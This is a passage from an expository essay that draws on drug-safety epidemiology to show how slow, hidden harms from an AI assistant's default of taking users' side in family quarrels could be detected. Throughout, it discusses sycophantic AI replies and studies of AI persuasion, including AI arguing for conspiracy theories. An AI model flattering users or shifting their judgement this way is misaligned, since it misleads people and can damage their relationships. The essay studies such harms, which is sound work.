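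The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to combined hormones or a placebo. *Getting It Right*, a 2006 article on clinical trials, reports that some critics believed so strongly in the benefit of hormones that they called the trial unethical, because half the women would miss out. The US National Institutes of Health halted this part of the trial in 2002, after about five years. Coronary heart disease was 29% more common in the hormone group (95% confidence interval 2% to 63%), and stroke was 41% more common.

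One explanation is that the women who took hormones in the earlier studies differed from those who did not. According to *Getting It Right*, hormone users tended to be leaner, better educated and more likely to seek medical care, and to smoke less and exercise more. Researchers call this healthy-user bias. It resembles confounding by indication but usually has the opposite effect, making a drug look safer than it is.

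A second explanation is that many studies began with women who were already taking hormones. In randomised trials, the risk of a heart attack rose during the first years of treatment and then fell. *Point*, a 2015 article on study design, explains that women who had come through those early years were therefore overrepresented among current users. The Women's Health Initiative also followed women who had chosen for themselves whether to take hormones. When researchers separated these women by time on treatment, the results for coronary heart disease agreed with the trial's. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* uses this case to illustrate new-user designs, which follow people from the day they start a drug.

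### Time that cannot include a death

Suissa blames a third problem, immortal time bias, and demonstrates it with a study of inhaled steroids for lung disease. The study counted patients as users if they filled a prescription within 90 days of leaving hospital. Patients who died before filling one counted as non-users. Users therefore could not have died before their first prescription, but the study still counted that period as time on the drug.

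Suissa rounds the study's figures to 12,000 patients in each group and assumes that users waited 45 days on average, for a total of about 1,500 person-years.

| | Users | Non-users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1,000 | 1,400 | |
| Person-years as the study counted them | 9,000 | 9,000 | |
| Deaths per 100 person-years | 11.1 | 15.6 | 0.71 |
| Person-years with the waiting time moved | 7,500 | 10,500 | |
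| Deaths per 100 person-years | 13.3 | 13.3 | 1.00 |

The apparent 29% reduction in deaths disappears. Real records from Saskatchewan gave the same result. The ratio moved from 0.69 to 1.00 once the analysis counted patients as users only from their first prescription.

Suissa finds the same error, immortal time bias, in four hormone studies. Two of them followed women after heart procedures, one counted strokes, and one counted deaths from any cause. They therefore do not show that this bias produced the apparent protection against heart disease in healthy women. Separating women by length of treatment explains that result more directly.

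All three problems could affect a study of the supportive default. People who ask an assistant about their sister may already be getting on badly with her, which would make the assistant look harmful. People who have used it for years may be those whose relationships survived the first months.

Immortal time bias would be easy to miss. Suppose researchers define heavy users as people who have discussed a quarrel with their sister in at least 20 conversations during a year. A user usually has to stay in touch with her sister to reach 20. A user whose sister stopped calling in March might stop at five conversations and count as a light user. Heavy use would then appear to protect relationships, even if it had no effect.

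Observational studies are sometimes more accurate than this. *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* notes that systematic reviews generally find good agreement between observational and randomised results. But it also cites a finding that for 62% of topics studied both ways, the odds ratios differed by more than 50%.

### Revising the hormone warnings

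The trial's findings led to new warnings on the whole class of hormone products in the United States in January 2003, according to CancerNetwork's *FDA Removes Black Box Warning for Breast Cancer and Other Indications*. Yet a separate group of women in the trial who took oestrogen alone had no significant increase in coronary heart disease. Most participants had also started treatment long after menopause, when their risk of heart disease was already raised, according to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review. Later analyses suggested that younger women might face different risks.

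In November 2025 the FDA announced that, on the recommendation of an expert panel, it would remove boxed warnings, the most prominent kind, from hormone therapies for menopause (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies for menopause*). In February 2026 it approved the first six revised labels, which removed the statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the box. It cited randomised studies in which women who started treatment within ten years of menopause had fewer fractures and a lower overall death rate. According to *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (EconoTimes, 2026), the FDA revised the labels of three oestrogen patches in October, though these still mention heart disease and breast cancer outside the box.

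The trial's result was therefore sound for the women in it, but regulators had applied it to many women unlike them. A trial of the supportive default could mislead in the same way. If most participants had close friends to correct the assistant's one-sided advice, the trial might show no harm, and researchers could conclude little from it about people who have nobody else to ask.

### Following people through health records

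Unlike spontaneous reports, health records include people who took a drug and stayed well. The FDA began building its Sentinel system in 2007, aiming to cover more than 100 million people. Hospitals and insurers keep their own records but convert them to a common format. The FDA sends them an analysis to run locally, then combines the results. A reaction can appear in the data even if nobody suspected the drug, and analysts can calculate how often it occurs among users and non-users.

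Suling and Pigeot point out that insurance data usually lack information on smoking, alcohol and body weight, so analysts cannot adjust for them. Smoking and weight were among the differences between hormone users and other women. Analysts also cannot tell from a prescription whether the patient took the drug.

Self-controlled designs avoid part of this problem by comparing each person with themselves. Suppose 50 people each had one seizure during a year in which they took a certain drug for three months. Together they spent 150 months on the drug and 450 months off it. If 25 of the seizures happened on the drug and 25 off it, the rate ratio is

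(25/150) ÷ (25/450) = 3.

Education, genes and lifelong habits cannot explain the difference, because they were the same in both periods. But the comparison is valid only if the drug's effect fades when people stop taking it and the event does not change how likely they are to take it later.

The supportive default violates both conditions. A habit of not apologising may persist after a user stops consulting the assistant. People also consult the assistant because of quarrels, so conflicts would cluster around conversations with it even if the advice had no effect. Researchers might still use a self-controlled design to detect an immediate effect, such as an angry message sent the same evening, if they compared evenings with equally serious quarrels.

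Another safeguard is a negative control, a comparison in which the true effect should be zero. Suppose hormone users had also been 30% less likely than other women to die in road accidents. Hormones do not prevent road accidents, so that gap would reflect other differences between the two groups. If the same bias affected the heart results to the same degree, dividing the observed relative risk of 0.66 by 0.70 would give about 0.94, and most of the apparent benefit would disappear. The antihistamines and statins in the Qi team's search for bone damage served a similar purpose.

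For the supportive default, researchers could use a negative control, such as heavy use of the same assistant for spreadsheets. If spreadsheet users lose touch with their sisters as often as people who ask for personal advice, the advice is probably not the cause. The cause might be time spent at a screen, or something about people who use AI a lot. But a negative control can detect only biases that it shares with the main comparison, so this one would not show whether people ask for advice because the relationship is already failing.

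### What the chat logs leave out

Drug researchers infer exposure from prescriptions, while a developer has a record of every reply its assistant gives. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain how Anthropic's system for sorting conversations into labelled groups protects individual users. A Claude model leaves identifying details out of its summary of each conversation, and the system drops groups that contain too few people. If a second model scored the replies, Anthropic could estimate how often Claude takes the user's side in family quarrels.

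This is better exposure data than any drug regulator has, but the privacy protections limit its use. One million conversations about quarrels might come from a million people with one conversation each, or from 10,000 people with a hundred each. The second pattern is much more worrying if the harm builds up with repetition. Measuring repetition requires following the same person over time, and studying the harm requires linking that person to events outside the chat.

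Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that governments should help make such links. They distinguish three kinds of information, which different organisations usually hold:

- **Integration:** which industries and regions use a model, and how much. The companies that host models know this.
- **Usage:** what people do with an application. Its developer knows this.
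- **Impact:** what happens to people and society. Surveys, official statistics and incident reports can show this.

Stein and colleagues list anonymised chat logs, shared with users' consent, among the data that governments could request. These logs would support research on sycophancy, but they warn that people who know they are sharing their chats are not a typical sample. Companies may object that usage figures reveal business opportunities to competitors. People can also run openly released models on their own machines, where no company keeps a log.

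A version of Sentinel could avoid some of these obstacles. With users' consent, a developer could send a survey agency monthly counts of each participant's conversations about conflict and of the replies that took their side, but no text. The agency would ask participants how often they see their relatives and, where possible, ask the relatives too. The data would then include the sister even if she had never used an assistant. Some participants would use several assistants, though, so one developer's counts would miss part of their exposure.

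### Keeping some users without the norm

Even with linked data, confounding would remain because users choose how often to ask for advice. A developer can remove that problem by randomly choosing which users get the norm. But developers usually release a new version to everyone within days, leaving no comparison group.

In a holdout, the developer keeps a small random group of users on a neutral assistant after everyone else receives the supportive default. The holdout has to last at least as long as the harm takes to appear. During that time, the developer can give both groups each new model and vary only the instruction about personal conflicts. Keeping the holdout group on an old model for five years instead would be unfair to them and would confuse the comparison, because the old model would be worse at everything else.

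Some people in the neutral group would leave for a more flattering competitor. The researchers would have to keep surveying them and count them in the group they were randomly assigned to. Otherwise, the neutral group would increasingly consist of people who enjoy being challenged.

Effects on non-users cause a different difficulty. If one sister has the supportive assistant and the other has the neutral one, both lose the relationship, and the comparison shows no difference between them. Developers rarely know who is related to whom, but they could assign whole towns instead of individuals and survey residents whether or not they use AI. This requires a larger study because people in the same town resemble one another. With *m* people surveyed per town and a correlation of *ρ* between their outcomes, the required number of people grows by a factor of

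1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With 1,000 people per town and a correlation of only 0.01 between residents of the same town, the required sample is about 11 times larger. Detecting a one-point change would take about 860,000 people, compared with 78,000 if individuals were assigned separately. Surveying fewer people in more towns would reduce the total, but few developers could keep thousands of towns on different versions for years.

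A staggered rollout is easier to arrange. Suppose a developer introduces the supportive default in one region in January and in another in July. Over the first half of the year, the share of adults who have lost touch with a sibling rises from 4.0% to 4.6% in the first region and from 4.0% to 4.3% in the second. Analysts subtract the second rise from the first and attribute the difference, 0.3 percentage points, to the norm. This is valid if the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which analysts can partly check by comparing the regions' trends in earlier years.

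Staggering works poorly for slow harms. Suppose again that the harm grows by a quarter of a percentage point for every month that a region has had the norm. By July, when the second region gets the norm, the first is 1.5 points worse off. Both regions then deteriorate at the same speed, so the gap stays at 1.5 points. After five years the harm in the first region has reached 15 points. A comparison with a holdout would show all of it, but the gap between the two regions is still only 1.5 points.

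Past version changes take even less work to study, because they have already happened. Analysts can look for a jump in some outcome on the release date and compare people who often discuss conflicts with people who use the assistant for other things. This would reveal a sudden effect, but a gradual one would be hard to separate from other changes that year. Releases also bundle many changes, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 did. That update lasted only days, too short a time for any slow effect on relationships.

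### Two studies of large populations

Two studies from 2025 used the release of new models to look for effects on large numbers of people. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) examined whether chatbots narrow the range of ideas people express. They suspect a feedback loop in which models learn common beliefs from human writing, repeat them to users, and later learn from what those users write. Over time, this could entrench existing values, including mistaken ones.

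Besides running simulations, one study analysed WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that users of OpenAI's models had agreed to share. The diversity of ideas in these conversations fell suddenly after new GPT versions were released, and stayed lower.

The timing makes a slow cultural trend an unlikely explanation. But a new version can attract different users or prompt existing users to try different tasks. If several newcomers each sent thousands of similar requests, measured diversity would fall even if nobody changed their mind. Comparing the same users before and after a release helps, but leaves out those who quit. The data also include no similar group that kept the old version. The finding is therefore reasonable evidence that conversations changed when the models did. It is much weaker evidence that people's values changed, since what people type to a chatbot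 may differ from what they say to their family or how they vote.

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) could attribute a change to AI more confidently. It examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts published from 2010 to 2024. It projected each word's frequency from the years before ChatGPT could have had much influence, and compared the projection with the actual frequency. If a word should appear in 1% of abstracts but appears in 5%, something has added it to at least 4% of them. By combining such words, the paper estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, and on as many as 40% in some groups of papers.

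The timing and the kind of words affected support that conclusion. The change was abrupt, followed the release of ChatGPT, and mainly affected style words such as "delves", which chatbots were known to overuse. The Covid-19 pandemic had also changed the vocabulary of abstracts, but mostly by adding words for its subject matter. No comparable event explains why scientists in many fields would suddenly start using words like "delves". Some may have picked them up from colleagues' papers without using AI themselves. In that case the true share of AI-assisted abstracts would be lower, though AI would probably still be the original source of the change.

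However, Kobak's team measured exposure, not harm. The extra words show that AI helped write many abstracts, but not whether those abstracts were less accurate or their authors had become worse at writing.

Researchers could try the same method on the supportive default. They could count how often public posts about family conflicts contain phrases that assistants often use when they take a user's side, such as "your feelings are valid". This could detect the norm's influence on people who have never used an assistant. But the language of therapy was spreading online before ChatGPT, so the projection would be less certain than it was for "delves". A woman who tells her sister that she is "setting a boundary" may have learned the phrase from an assistant, a podcast or her therapist.

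## Harms that appear years later

Nobody knows in advance how many years a holdout would need to run. Drugs offer some guidance, because several have injured people years or decades after going on sale. Diethylstilbestrol, rofecoxib and injected medroxyprogesterone are three of the best documented, and in all three, other evidence revealed the harm before reports of suspected reactions did.

### Which harms people report

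If a drug injures three of the 100,000 people who take it for a year, whether doctors notice depends on how common the injury already is. If it normally strikes one person in a million each year, doctors would expect 0.1 cases in a group this size, and three would be startling. If the injury is a heart attack, which 5 in 1,000 such people have every year anyway, doctors would expect 500 cases. Chance alone would move that number up or down by about 20, so nobody would notice three more.

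A larger effect may still not help a doctor who sees one patient. If a drug multiplies the risk of an event by *R*, the share of events among its users that the drug caused is

1 − 1/*R*.

If a drug doubles the risk of a heart attack, it causes half of the heart attacks among people who take it, and a doctor can't tell from any one heart attack whether the drug caused it. If a drug multiplies the risk of a condition by 100, it causes 99% of the cases among people who take it, so a doctor who blames the drug will nearly always be right.

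The longer a harm takes to appear, the harder it is to trace to a drug. A rash two days after the first dose of an antibiotic suggests that the antibiotic caused it, but a tumour ten years after the first dose of a drug gives little reason to suspect that drug, because the patient has probably taken many other medicines since. If the drug harms somebody other than the person who took it, the injured person's medical records may not mention the drug.

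### Diethylstilbestrol

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen first made in 1938. The FDA approved it for preventing miscarriage in 1947, according to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018), and advertisements recommended it for all pregnancies. A randomised trial published in 1953 found that it did not prevent miscarriage, but doctors kept prescribing it. The trial could not have revealed the drug's worst effect, because the children exposed to it in the womb were still infants.

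In 1966, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston began to see young women with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina. The hospital had never before recorded vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. One patient's mother mentioned that she had taken DES during pregnancy and wondered whether it had anything to do with the tumour.

*Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer, 1971) tested her idea with a case-control study, which compares the past exposure of people who already have a disease with that of similar people who do not. The researchers matched each of eight patients, aged 15 to 22, with four other women born at the same hospital within five days of her. They asked all the mothers about drugs, smoking, X-rays, bleeding and earlier miscarriages. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, compared with at most one of the other 32. The probability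 of such a gap by chance was below 1 in 100,000. Bleeding and earlier miscarriages were also more common among the patients' mothers, as one would expect, since doctors prescribed DES for both problems, but those links were weaker. The FDA warned against using DES in pregnancy that same year.

By then, 24 years had passed since the approval. Estimates of how many American women took the drug while pregnant range from 2 million to 4.8 million.

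Governments set up reporting systems only in the 1960s, but a modern system would also have had difficulty detecting the link. The patients had never taken DES themselves, and doctors had prescribed it to their mothers about two decades earlier. Researchers found the link because the cancer was so unusual in young women that eight cases prompted a study. UChicago Medicine notes that the daughters also have a higher risk of breast cancer after the age of 40, but that disease is common enough that eight cases at a Boston hospital would not have stood out.

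Following exposed daughters from birth would have been a slow way to find the vaginal cancers, because they were rare even among exposed women. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) cites a group of 4,822 exposed women in which four, or about one in 1,200, developed this type of cancer, when 0.15 cases were expected.

Some daughters may still face a raised risk of these cancers 60 years after their mothers took DES. White and colleagues compared American women born between 1947 and 1971, when doctors commonly prescribed the drug, with women born earlier. The later group had 3.2 times the expected number of cases at ages 45 to 49 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 15.8) and 1.8 times at ages 60 to 64 (1.03 to 3.4), but no excess at 55 to 59. The intervals are wide, and most women born in those years were never exposed to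 DES, which would dilute any effect.

### Rofecoxib

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999, and more than 80 million people had used it by the time Merck withdrew it in September 2004. The drug raised the risk of heart attacks, which were already common among the older patients who took it for joint pain.

Two important randomised trials found the harm, although neither was designed to look for it. The first, VIGOR, mainly compared how much rofecoxib and naproxen, an older painkiller, damaged the stomach and gut. In results that reached the FDA in June 2000, 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen. Because the trial had no placebo group, this could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, and the second explanation initially prevailed. The experiments by Cheng's team are similarly ambiguous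 because they had no neutral assistant for comparison.

The second trial, APPROVe, compared rofecoxib with a placebo to test whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel. Patients taking rofecoxib had about twice as many heart attacks as those taking the placebo, according to *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS*. The extra risk of heart attack and stroke appeared after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug the month the results came out.

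*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) examined when other methods could have detected the problem. The study's search of VigiBase, the global database of reports, found no report of a heart attack with rofecoxib until late 2003. The gamma-Poisson estimate crossed its usual threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug was withdrawn. The database eventually held 2,422 such reports, and 93% of them concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported afterwards. By 2006 the lower limit of the estimate had reached 48, although the drug only roughly doubled the risk.

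The search may have missed some early reports, because the dictionary terms that Patadia and colleagues list do not include plain "myocardial infarction". But the late surge suggests that publicity, and perhaps lawyers, prompted most of the reports. The heart attacks were already in hospital records, but hardly anyone had connected them with a painkiller.

In seven European health-record databases covering about 30 million people, the same researchers found that the relative risk was already 4.5 by the third quarter of 2000 and later settled at about 2. Their method did not correct for confounding, and researchers usually receive such data six months to a year late, so a warning in 2001 would have been more realistic.

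Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues also used British records to test how early rofecoxib's cardiovascular harms could have been detected (*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, 2026). A case-control study compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 users who had not. Current users had an 18% higher risk than past users, and the difference would have become statistically significant three years after launch. A case-crossover study compared each patient's use of the drug just before the event with their use in earlier months. It found an 83% higher risk, which would have become statistically significant after two years.

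The faster design can overstate a new product's harms while its use is growing. As a drug becomes more popular, patients are more likely to be taking it this month than six months ago, whether or not it harms them. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the case-crossover estimate. After two years, that estimate was nearly four times the normal risk, far above the final 83% increase, and growing use may explain part of the difference. AI assistants have spread much faster than rofecoxib did, so the same bias could be severe.

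The total damage is uncertain. Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest that there could have been 1.3 million additional cardiovascular events worldwide, based on an excess of 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients in the APPROVe trial. This estimate is probably too high, because it applies the trial's excess to all 80 million users, many of whom took the drug only when they were in pain.

### Injected medroxyprogesterone

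Medroxyprogesterone acetate, best known as Depo-Provera, is a contraceptive injected every three months. About 74 million women use it each year, according to *Medroxyprogesterone acetate and meningioma* (Roland, Froelich and Weill, 2025). Using it for years raises the risk of meningioma, a usually benign tumour of the membranes around the brain. Most of these tumours grow slowly, but they can press on the brain and require surgery.

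The first case report, in 2000, described a man who had taken the drug by mouth for kidney cancer. Over the next two decades, Indonesian hospitals, where many patients had used the injections, published several studies that suggested a link. In one study, 155 of 212 women who had surgery for tumours had used the injections, and those who had used them for more than 15 years had over four times the usual odds of a tumour. Researchers elsewhere largely overlooked this work, much of which appeared in journals outside the main medical index.

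A 2012 study had found no increased risk. *Progestogen use and the risk of intracranial meningioma*, a 2026 review, points out that the earlier study covered only hormone treatment after menopause and grouped together all progestogens, the hormone family that includes medroxyprogesterone. The harmless ones could therefore have hidden the effect of the others.

The decisive evidence came from a national database of medical claims. In *Use of progestogens and the risk of intracranial meningioma*, Roland, Neumann and colleagues (2024) identified 18,061 women in France who had surgery for meningioma between 2009 and 2018 and matched each with five women of the same age from the same area. Nine of the women with meningioma had recently used medroxyprogesterone injections, compared with 11 of the 90,305 matched women, an odds ratio of 5.55 (95% confidence interval 2.27 to 13.56). The excess was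 among women who had used the injections for a year or more.

Nine patients is a small sample, but later studies support the finding. *Hormonal contraceptives and the risk of meningioma*, a Swedish register study, found an odds ratio of 5.49. An American study of private insurance data found a lower ratio of 1.68, which rose with longer use. The EMA's safety committee recommended new warnings in September 2024, and the American label gained a warning in December 2025.

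French surgeons could hardly have spotted the link themselves. If the ratio of 5.55 is right, the injections caused about seven of those 18,061 operations, over ten years and across the whole country. The researchers looked for it because they already knew that three related hormones caused the same tumour. Doctors had described the first cases in patients taking one of these, cyproterone, in 2007.

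People reported very few of the tumours. According to SAHPRA (2025), the South African medicines regulator, there were 32 reported cases worldwide between 2004 and 2024, and the regulator took this as a sign that the risk was small. Roland, Froelich and Weill estimate that the injections cause between 2,800 and 18,000 tumours a year. That range may be too high, because it uses tumour rates for women aged 35 to 44, and many users are younger. But even if the lower figure were ten times too high, there would have been 5,600 cases in 20 years, and 32 reports would be 0.6% of them. The risk to any one woman is small, about 2 additional cases per 10,000 users a year in the Swedish study, but the number of reports was not good evidence for that.

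Suppose one AI user in ten often asks for advice about family quarrels, and the supportive default doubles those users' risk of losing touch with a relative. If the other nine are unaffected, the risk among all AI users rises by only 10%. Researchers who compare people who use AI with people who don't could easily miss this increase, just as researchers before the 2012 study missed the effect of one hormone among many.

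### Withdrawn anti-obesity drugs

Three cases chosen for their long delays cannot show how long the delay typically is. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) examines a whole class of drugs instead. It identifies 25 weight-loss drugs withdrawn between 1964 and 2009 because of adverse reactions, and records when the reaction that led to each withdrawal was first reported.

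| Reason for withdrawal | Median time from launch to first report | Middle half of the drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Heart damage | 5.5 years | 1.3 to 15 years |
| Drug abuse | 15 years | 5.5 to 24 years |
| All reasons | 10 years | 3 to 20 years |

The time between a drug's launch and the first reports of harm can range from less than a year to decades. Reports of psychiatric reactions to rimonabant appeared within a year of its launch in 2006. Phenylpropanolamine went on sale in 1947, and the first report of the strokes that ended its use came 38 years later. Benfluorex had been on sale for 27 years before doctors began to report damaged heart valves in 2003. Onakpoya and colleagues cite an estimate of at least 1,300 deaths from the drug in France alone.

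Abuse may have taken longer to surface than heart damage because it develops gradually and people who enjoy a drug seldom complain about it. Harm from the supportive default also develops gradually, and people who enjoy the support seldom complain. But part of the gap reflects when the drugs were launched. All the drugs withdrawn for abuse went on sale between 1939 and 1974, some of them before any reporting system existed. The drugs withdrawn for heart damage include two launched in 1995 and 2001, and reports of harm from both appeared within about a year.

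These intervals include the time it took someone to suspect the drug, so they are not pure latencies. They may also understate how long harms can stay hidden, because a list of withdrawn drugs excludes any drug whose harm nobody has recognised. Reports did eventually work, however, since the evidence cited for withdrawal consisted of case reports for 80% of the drugs.

### Latency and growth

A long latency does more damage when a product is spreading quickly. If the number of people who have ever been exposed doubles every *T* years, and a harm takes *L* years to appear, the share of them who have been exposed long enough to show it is

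2^(−*L*/*T*).

If the number of users doubles every six months and a harm takes three years to appear, the number doubles six times in that period, so only 1/2⁶, or 1 in 64, of users have been exposed long enough for the harm to appear. By the time the first million users reach that point, another 63 million have started.

| Latency | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years |
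|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1.4 |
| 3 years | 1 in 64 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2.8 |
| 5.5 years | 1 in 2,048 | 1 in 45 | 1 in 6.7 |

Suppose the supportive default eventually causes one user in 1,000 to lose a close relationship. After three years, 1,000 of the 64 million users would have lost one, and another 63,000 would lose one later if their exposure so far was enough to cause it. An analyst who divided the visible losses by the number of users would get a rate of 1 in 64,000. If one loss in 10,000 leads to a report, as in the invented figures used earlier, the 1,000 losses would probably produce no reports.

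The type of harm determines how many of the later losses the developer could still prevent. Exposure to DES ended at birth, so stopping the drug in 1971 did not help the daughters already born. The risk from medroxyprogesterone builds up over years of use, and some tumours shrink when women stop the injections. If the supportive default works like the injections, withdrawing it at the three-year mark would spare most of the 63,000. If a few months of it are enough to permanently change how people handle conflict, withdrawal would come too late for them.

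Slow confirmation adds to the number exposed. With a doubling every six months, each additional year of investigation multiplies it by four.

Mengesha's team estimates that the number of weekly chatbot users in the United States doubled about every eight months in 2024 and 2025. At that pace, a harm that takes three years to appear would be visible in about one user in 22. But by the end of 2025 these users made up most of the country's population, so the number of new users has to fall.

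When growth stops, the figures become misleading in the opposite direction. Over the next three years, the remaining users reach the point when the harm appears, and the share of users harmed rises from 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 1,000. The assistant would appear to have become 64 times more dangerous, though its behaviour had not changed.

### Harm from an earlier version

A developer might release a new version of its assistant every six months, introduce the supportive default in one version, and remove it two and a half years later because of early research. If the harm takes three years to appear, the first users to lose touch with a sister would do so six months after the correction. Anyone who reported the loss would probably name the neutral version they were using at the time. The reports would count against the corrected versions, so the developer might conclude that the correction had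 caused the problem.

Recording total exposure across versions would avoid this. In a French study of cyproterone, women who had taken more than 60 grams in total, or roughly five years of treatment, had about 20 times the usual risk of meningioma. For the supportive default, the equivalent would be the number of times an assistant had taken a user's side in a conflict, counted across all versions. The developer would have to keep that count for years, including for users who had left.

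Some effects could take much longer than three years to appear. A thirteen-year-old who takes every quarrel to an assistant may not try living with a partner until a dozen years later. Children of heavy users could be affected without using AI, for example by growing up with parents who rarely apologise. Effects through institutions are slower still. If a school board adopts a discipline code in 2026 after consulting an assistant, the first pupils to spend their whole schooling under it will leave in about 2039. By then, the board may not remember consulting the assistant.

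The long delay before some drug harms appear is not evidence that harm from the supportive default would also take years to appear. Tumours grow slowly for biological reasons that don't apply to advice about a sister. Harm from the default might appear within weeks and then level off, or there might be no lasting harm, and only longer studies can settle which it is.

### How long researchers have followed AI users

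Experiments on AI users from 2025 and 2026 have followed people for weeks: three in the trial by Ibrahim's team, about four in the Zhao team's study of giving up AI, and eight in the political persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues.

The persuasion experiment lasted eight weeks. In the review of anti-obesity drugs, the median delay was about 36 times as long for heart damage and about 100 times as long for drug abuse. The APPROVe trial detected rofecoxib's effect after 18 months of treatment, nearly ten times the length of the persuasion experiment.

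The study of Reddit's ChatGPT forum covers three years, but users contributed an average of only about 1.5 posts each. It therefore tracks the forum over time while providing little evidence of how any one person changed.

No study of ChatGPT users could yet have lasted as long as the drug harms took to appear. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so even its first users have had it for only about four years. Researchers who enrol people now would also have to keep them in the study. If 5% of the remaining participants dropped out each month, only 16% would be left after three years. Participants who had lost touch with their families might be especially hard to find.

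In the DES study, Herbst and colleagues avoided a 20-year wait by starting with women who were already ill and working backwards. Researchers could likewise recruit adults who have stopped speaking to a sibling, match them with adults of the same age and town who have not, and ask both groups for permission to examine their past conversations with AI assistants. Saved conversations would be more reliable than mothers' memories of a pregnancy two decades earlier.

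Such a study can be small if the effect is large. Suppose 30% of the comparison group had often received supportive replies about family conflicts. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the study would need about 140 people in each group to detect a doubling of the odds, and about 2,200 to detect a 20% increase. The researchers would still have to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the troubles that led people to ask for it. Conversations from before the relationship began to fail would help, if the participants had kept them.

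## Norms that change how people judge them

DES damaged the bodies of the young women in the study, but it didn't change anyone's view that a tumour is a harm. An AI norm might change both what happens to people and how they judge it. For example, a woman whose assistant has taken her side for years may lose touch with her sister and also come to think that this doesn't matter much.

This is the most serious difference between drugs and norms. Written out as an argument, it runs as follows:

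- Surveillance detects a harm only if people recognise the outcome as bad.
- A norm can change which outcomes people recognise as bad.
- Complaints about a norm may therefore fall while its harm, by the standard people held beforehand, grows.

Suppose 100,000 users lose a close relationship in one year and 150,000 do so a few years later, while the share who regard it as a real loss falls from 60% to 30%. If one in 100 of those who regard it as a real loss files a report, reports fall by a quarter, from 600 to 450, even though the number of lost relationships has risen by half. Reports fall because fewer people recognize a loss, which is the first step in reporting and comes before anybody asks what caused it.

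### Harms that nobody minds

Surveillance clearly depends on people recognising harms when it uses spontaneous reports, but less obviously when it uses records. A hospital database contains a heart attack whatever the patient thinks of it, and a survey agency could count how often siblings speak without asking whether they mind. But somebody has to choose what to count and decide whether a rise or a fall is worse, and if that person uses an assistant, its norms may have changed their judgement too.

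Some drugs also affect their users' judgement. A patient who is addicted to a painkiller may see nothing wrong with taking it, but their doctor, pharmacist and family have usually not taken it and can object. A popular AI assistant leaves fewer unaffected people who could object, because the therapist, the survey designer and the sister may all consult assistants that follow the same default.

### Can an assistant change people's standards?

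AI systems can change minds in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared them with professional canvassers and champion debaters across 18,978 conversations (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, 2026). The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and raised nearly three times as much real money for charity as the canvassers.

People may also defend their views less against an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI argued against participants' opinions on matters such as the best time of day to exercise. Participants who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to another person. Many people in pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, which left little point in arguing.

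The effects look much smaller outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of them in real-world use. Velez and colleagues tested covert persuasion over eight weeks and found only a small effect, although they chose basic income as the topic because they expected opinions on it to be relatively easy to shift. Views about what sisters owe each other are probably harder to shift.

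The supportive default works by agreeing with people, and the evidence on agreement conflicts. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, and did not increase it even when the researchers had told the AI to strengthen those views. Yet participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues felt more in the right after a sycophantic reply. In the written scenarios, they also scored about 0.6 points higher on moral trust in the assistant, against a baseline of about 4.4. People may be less sure of themselves after a quarrel than they are about political issues such as immigration, so agreement could affect them more.

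People's approval of an AI is a poor guide to whether its influence on them was good. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Both versions changed beliefs substantially. Compared with people who heard the case against the conspiracy, those who heard the case for it rated the AI as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterward. A later correction reversed the change in belief.

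None of these studies measured whether people's standards changed. Someone can decide that their sister was wrong on one occasion without deciding that estrangement is no great loss. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the term "performative target shift" for the general possibility that an AI system influences the values people later use to evaluate it. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has yet demonstrated it for a norm like the supportive default.

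### A model of values that lag behind

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, models what such a feedback loop could do over time. It represents a person's values as a position in space. A second position is the assistant's estimate of those values, based on past behaviour. A third represents the values that would serve the person best in present circumstances, and it moves as circumstances change.

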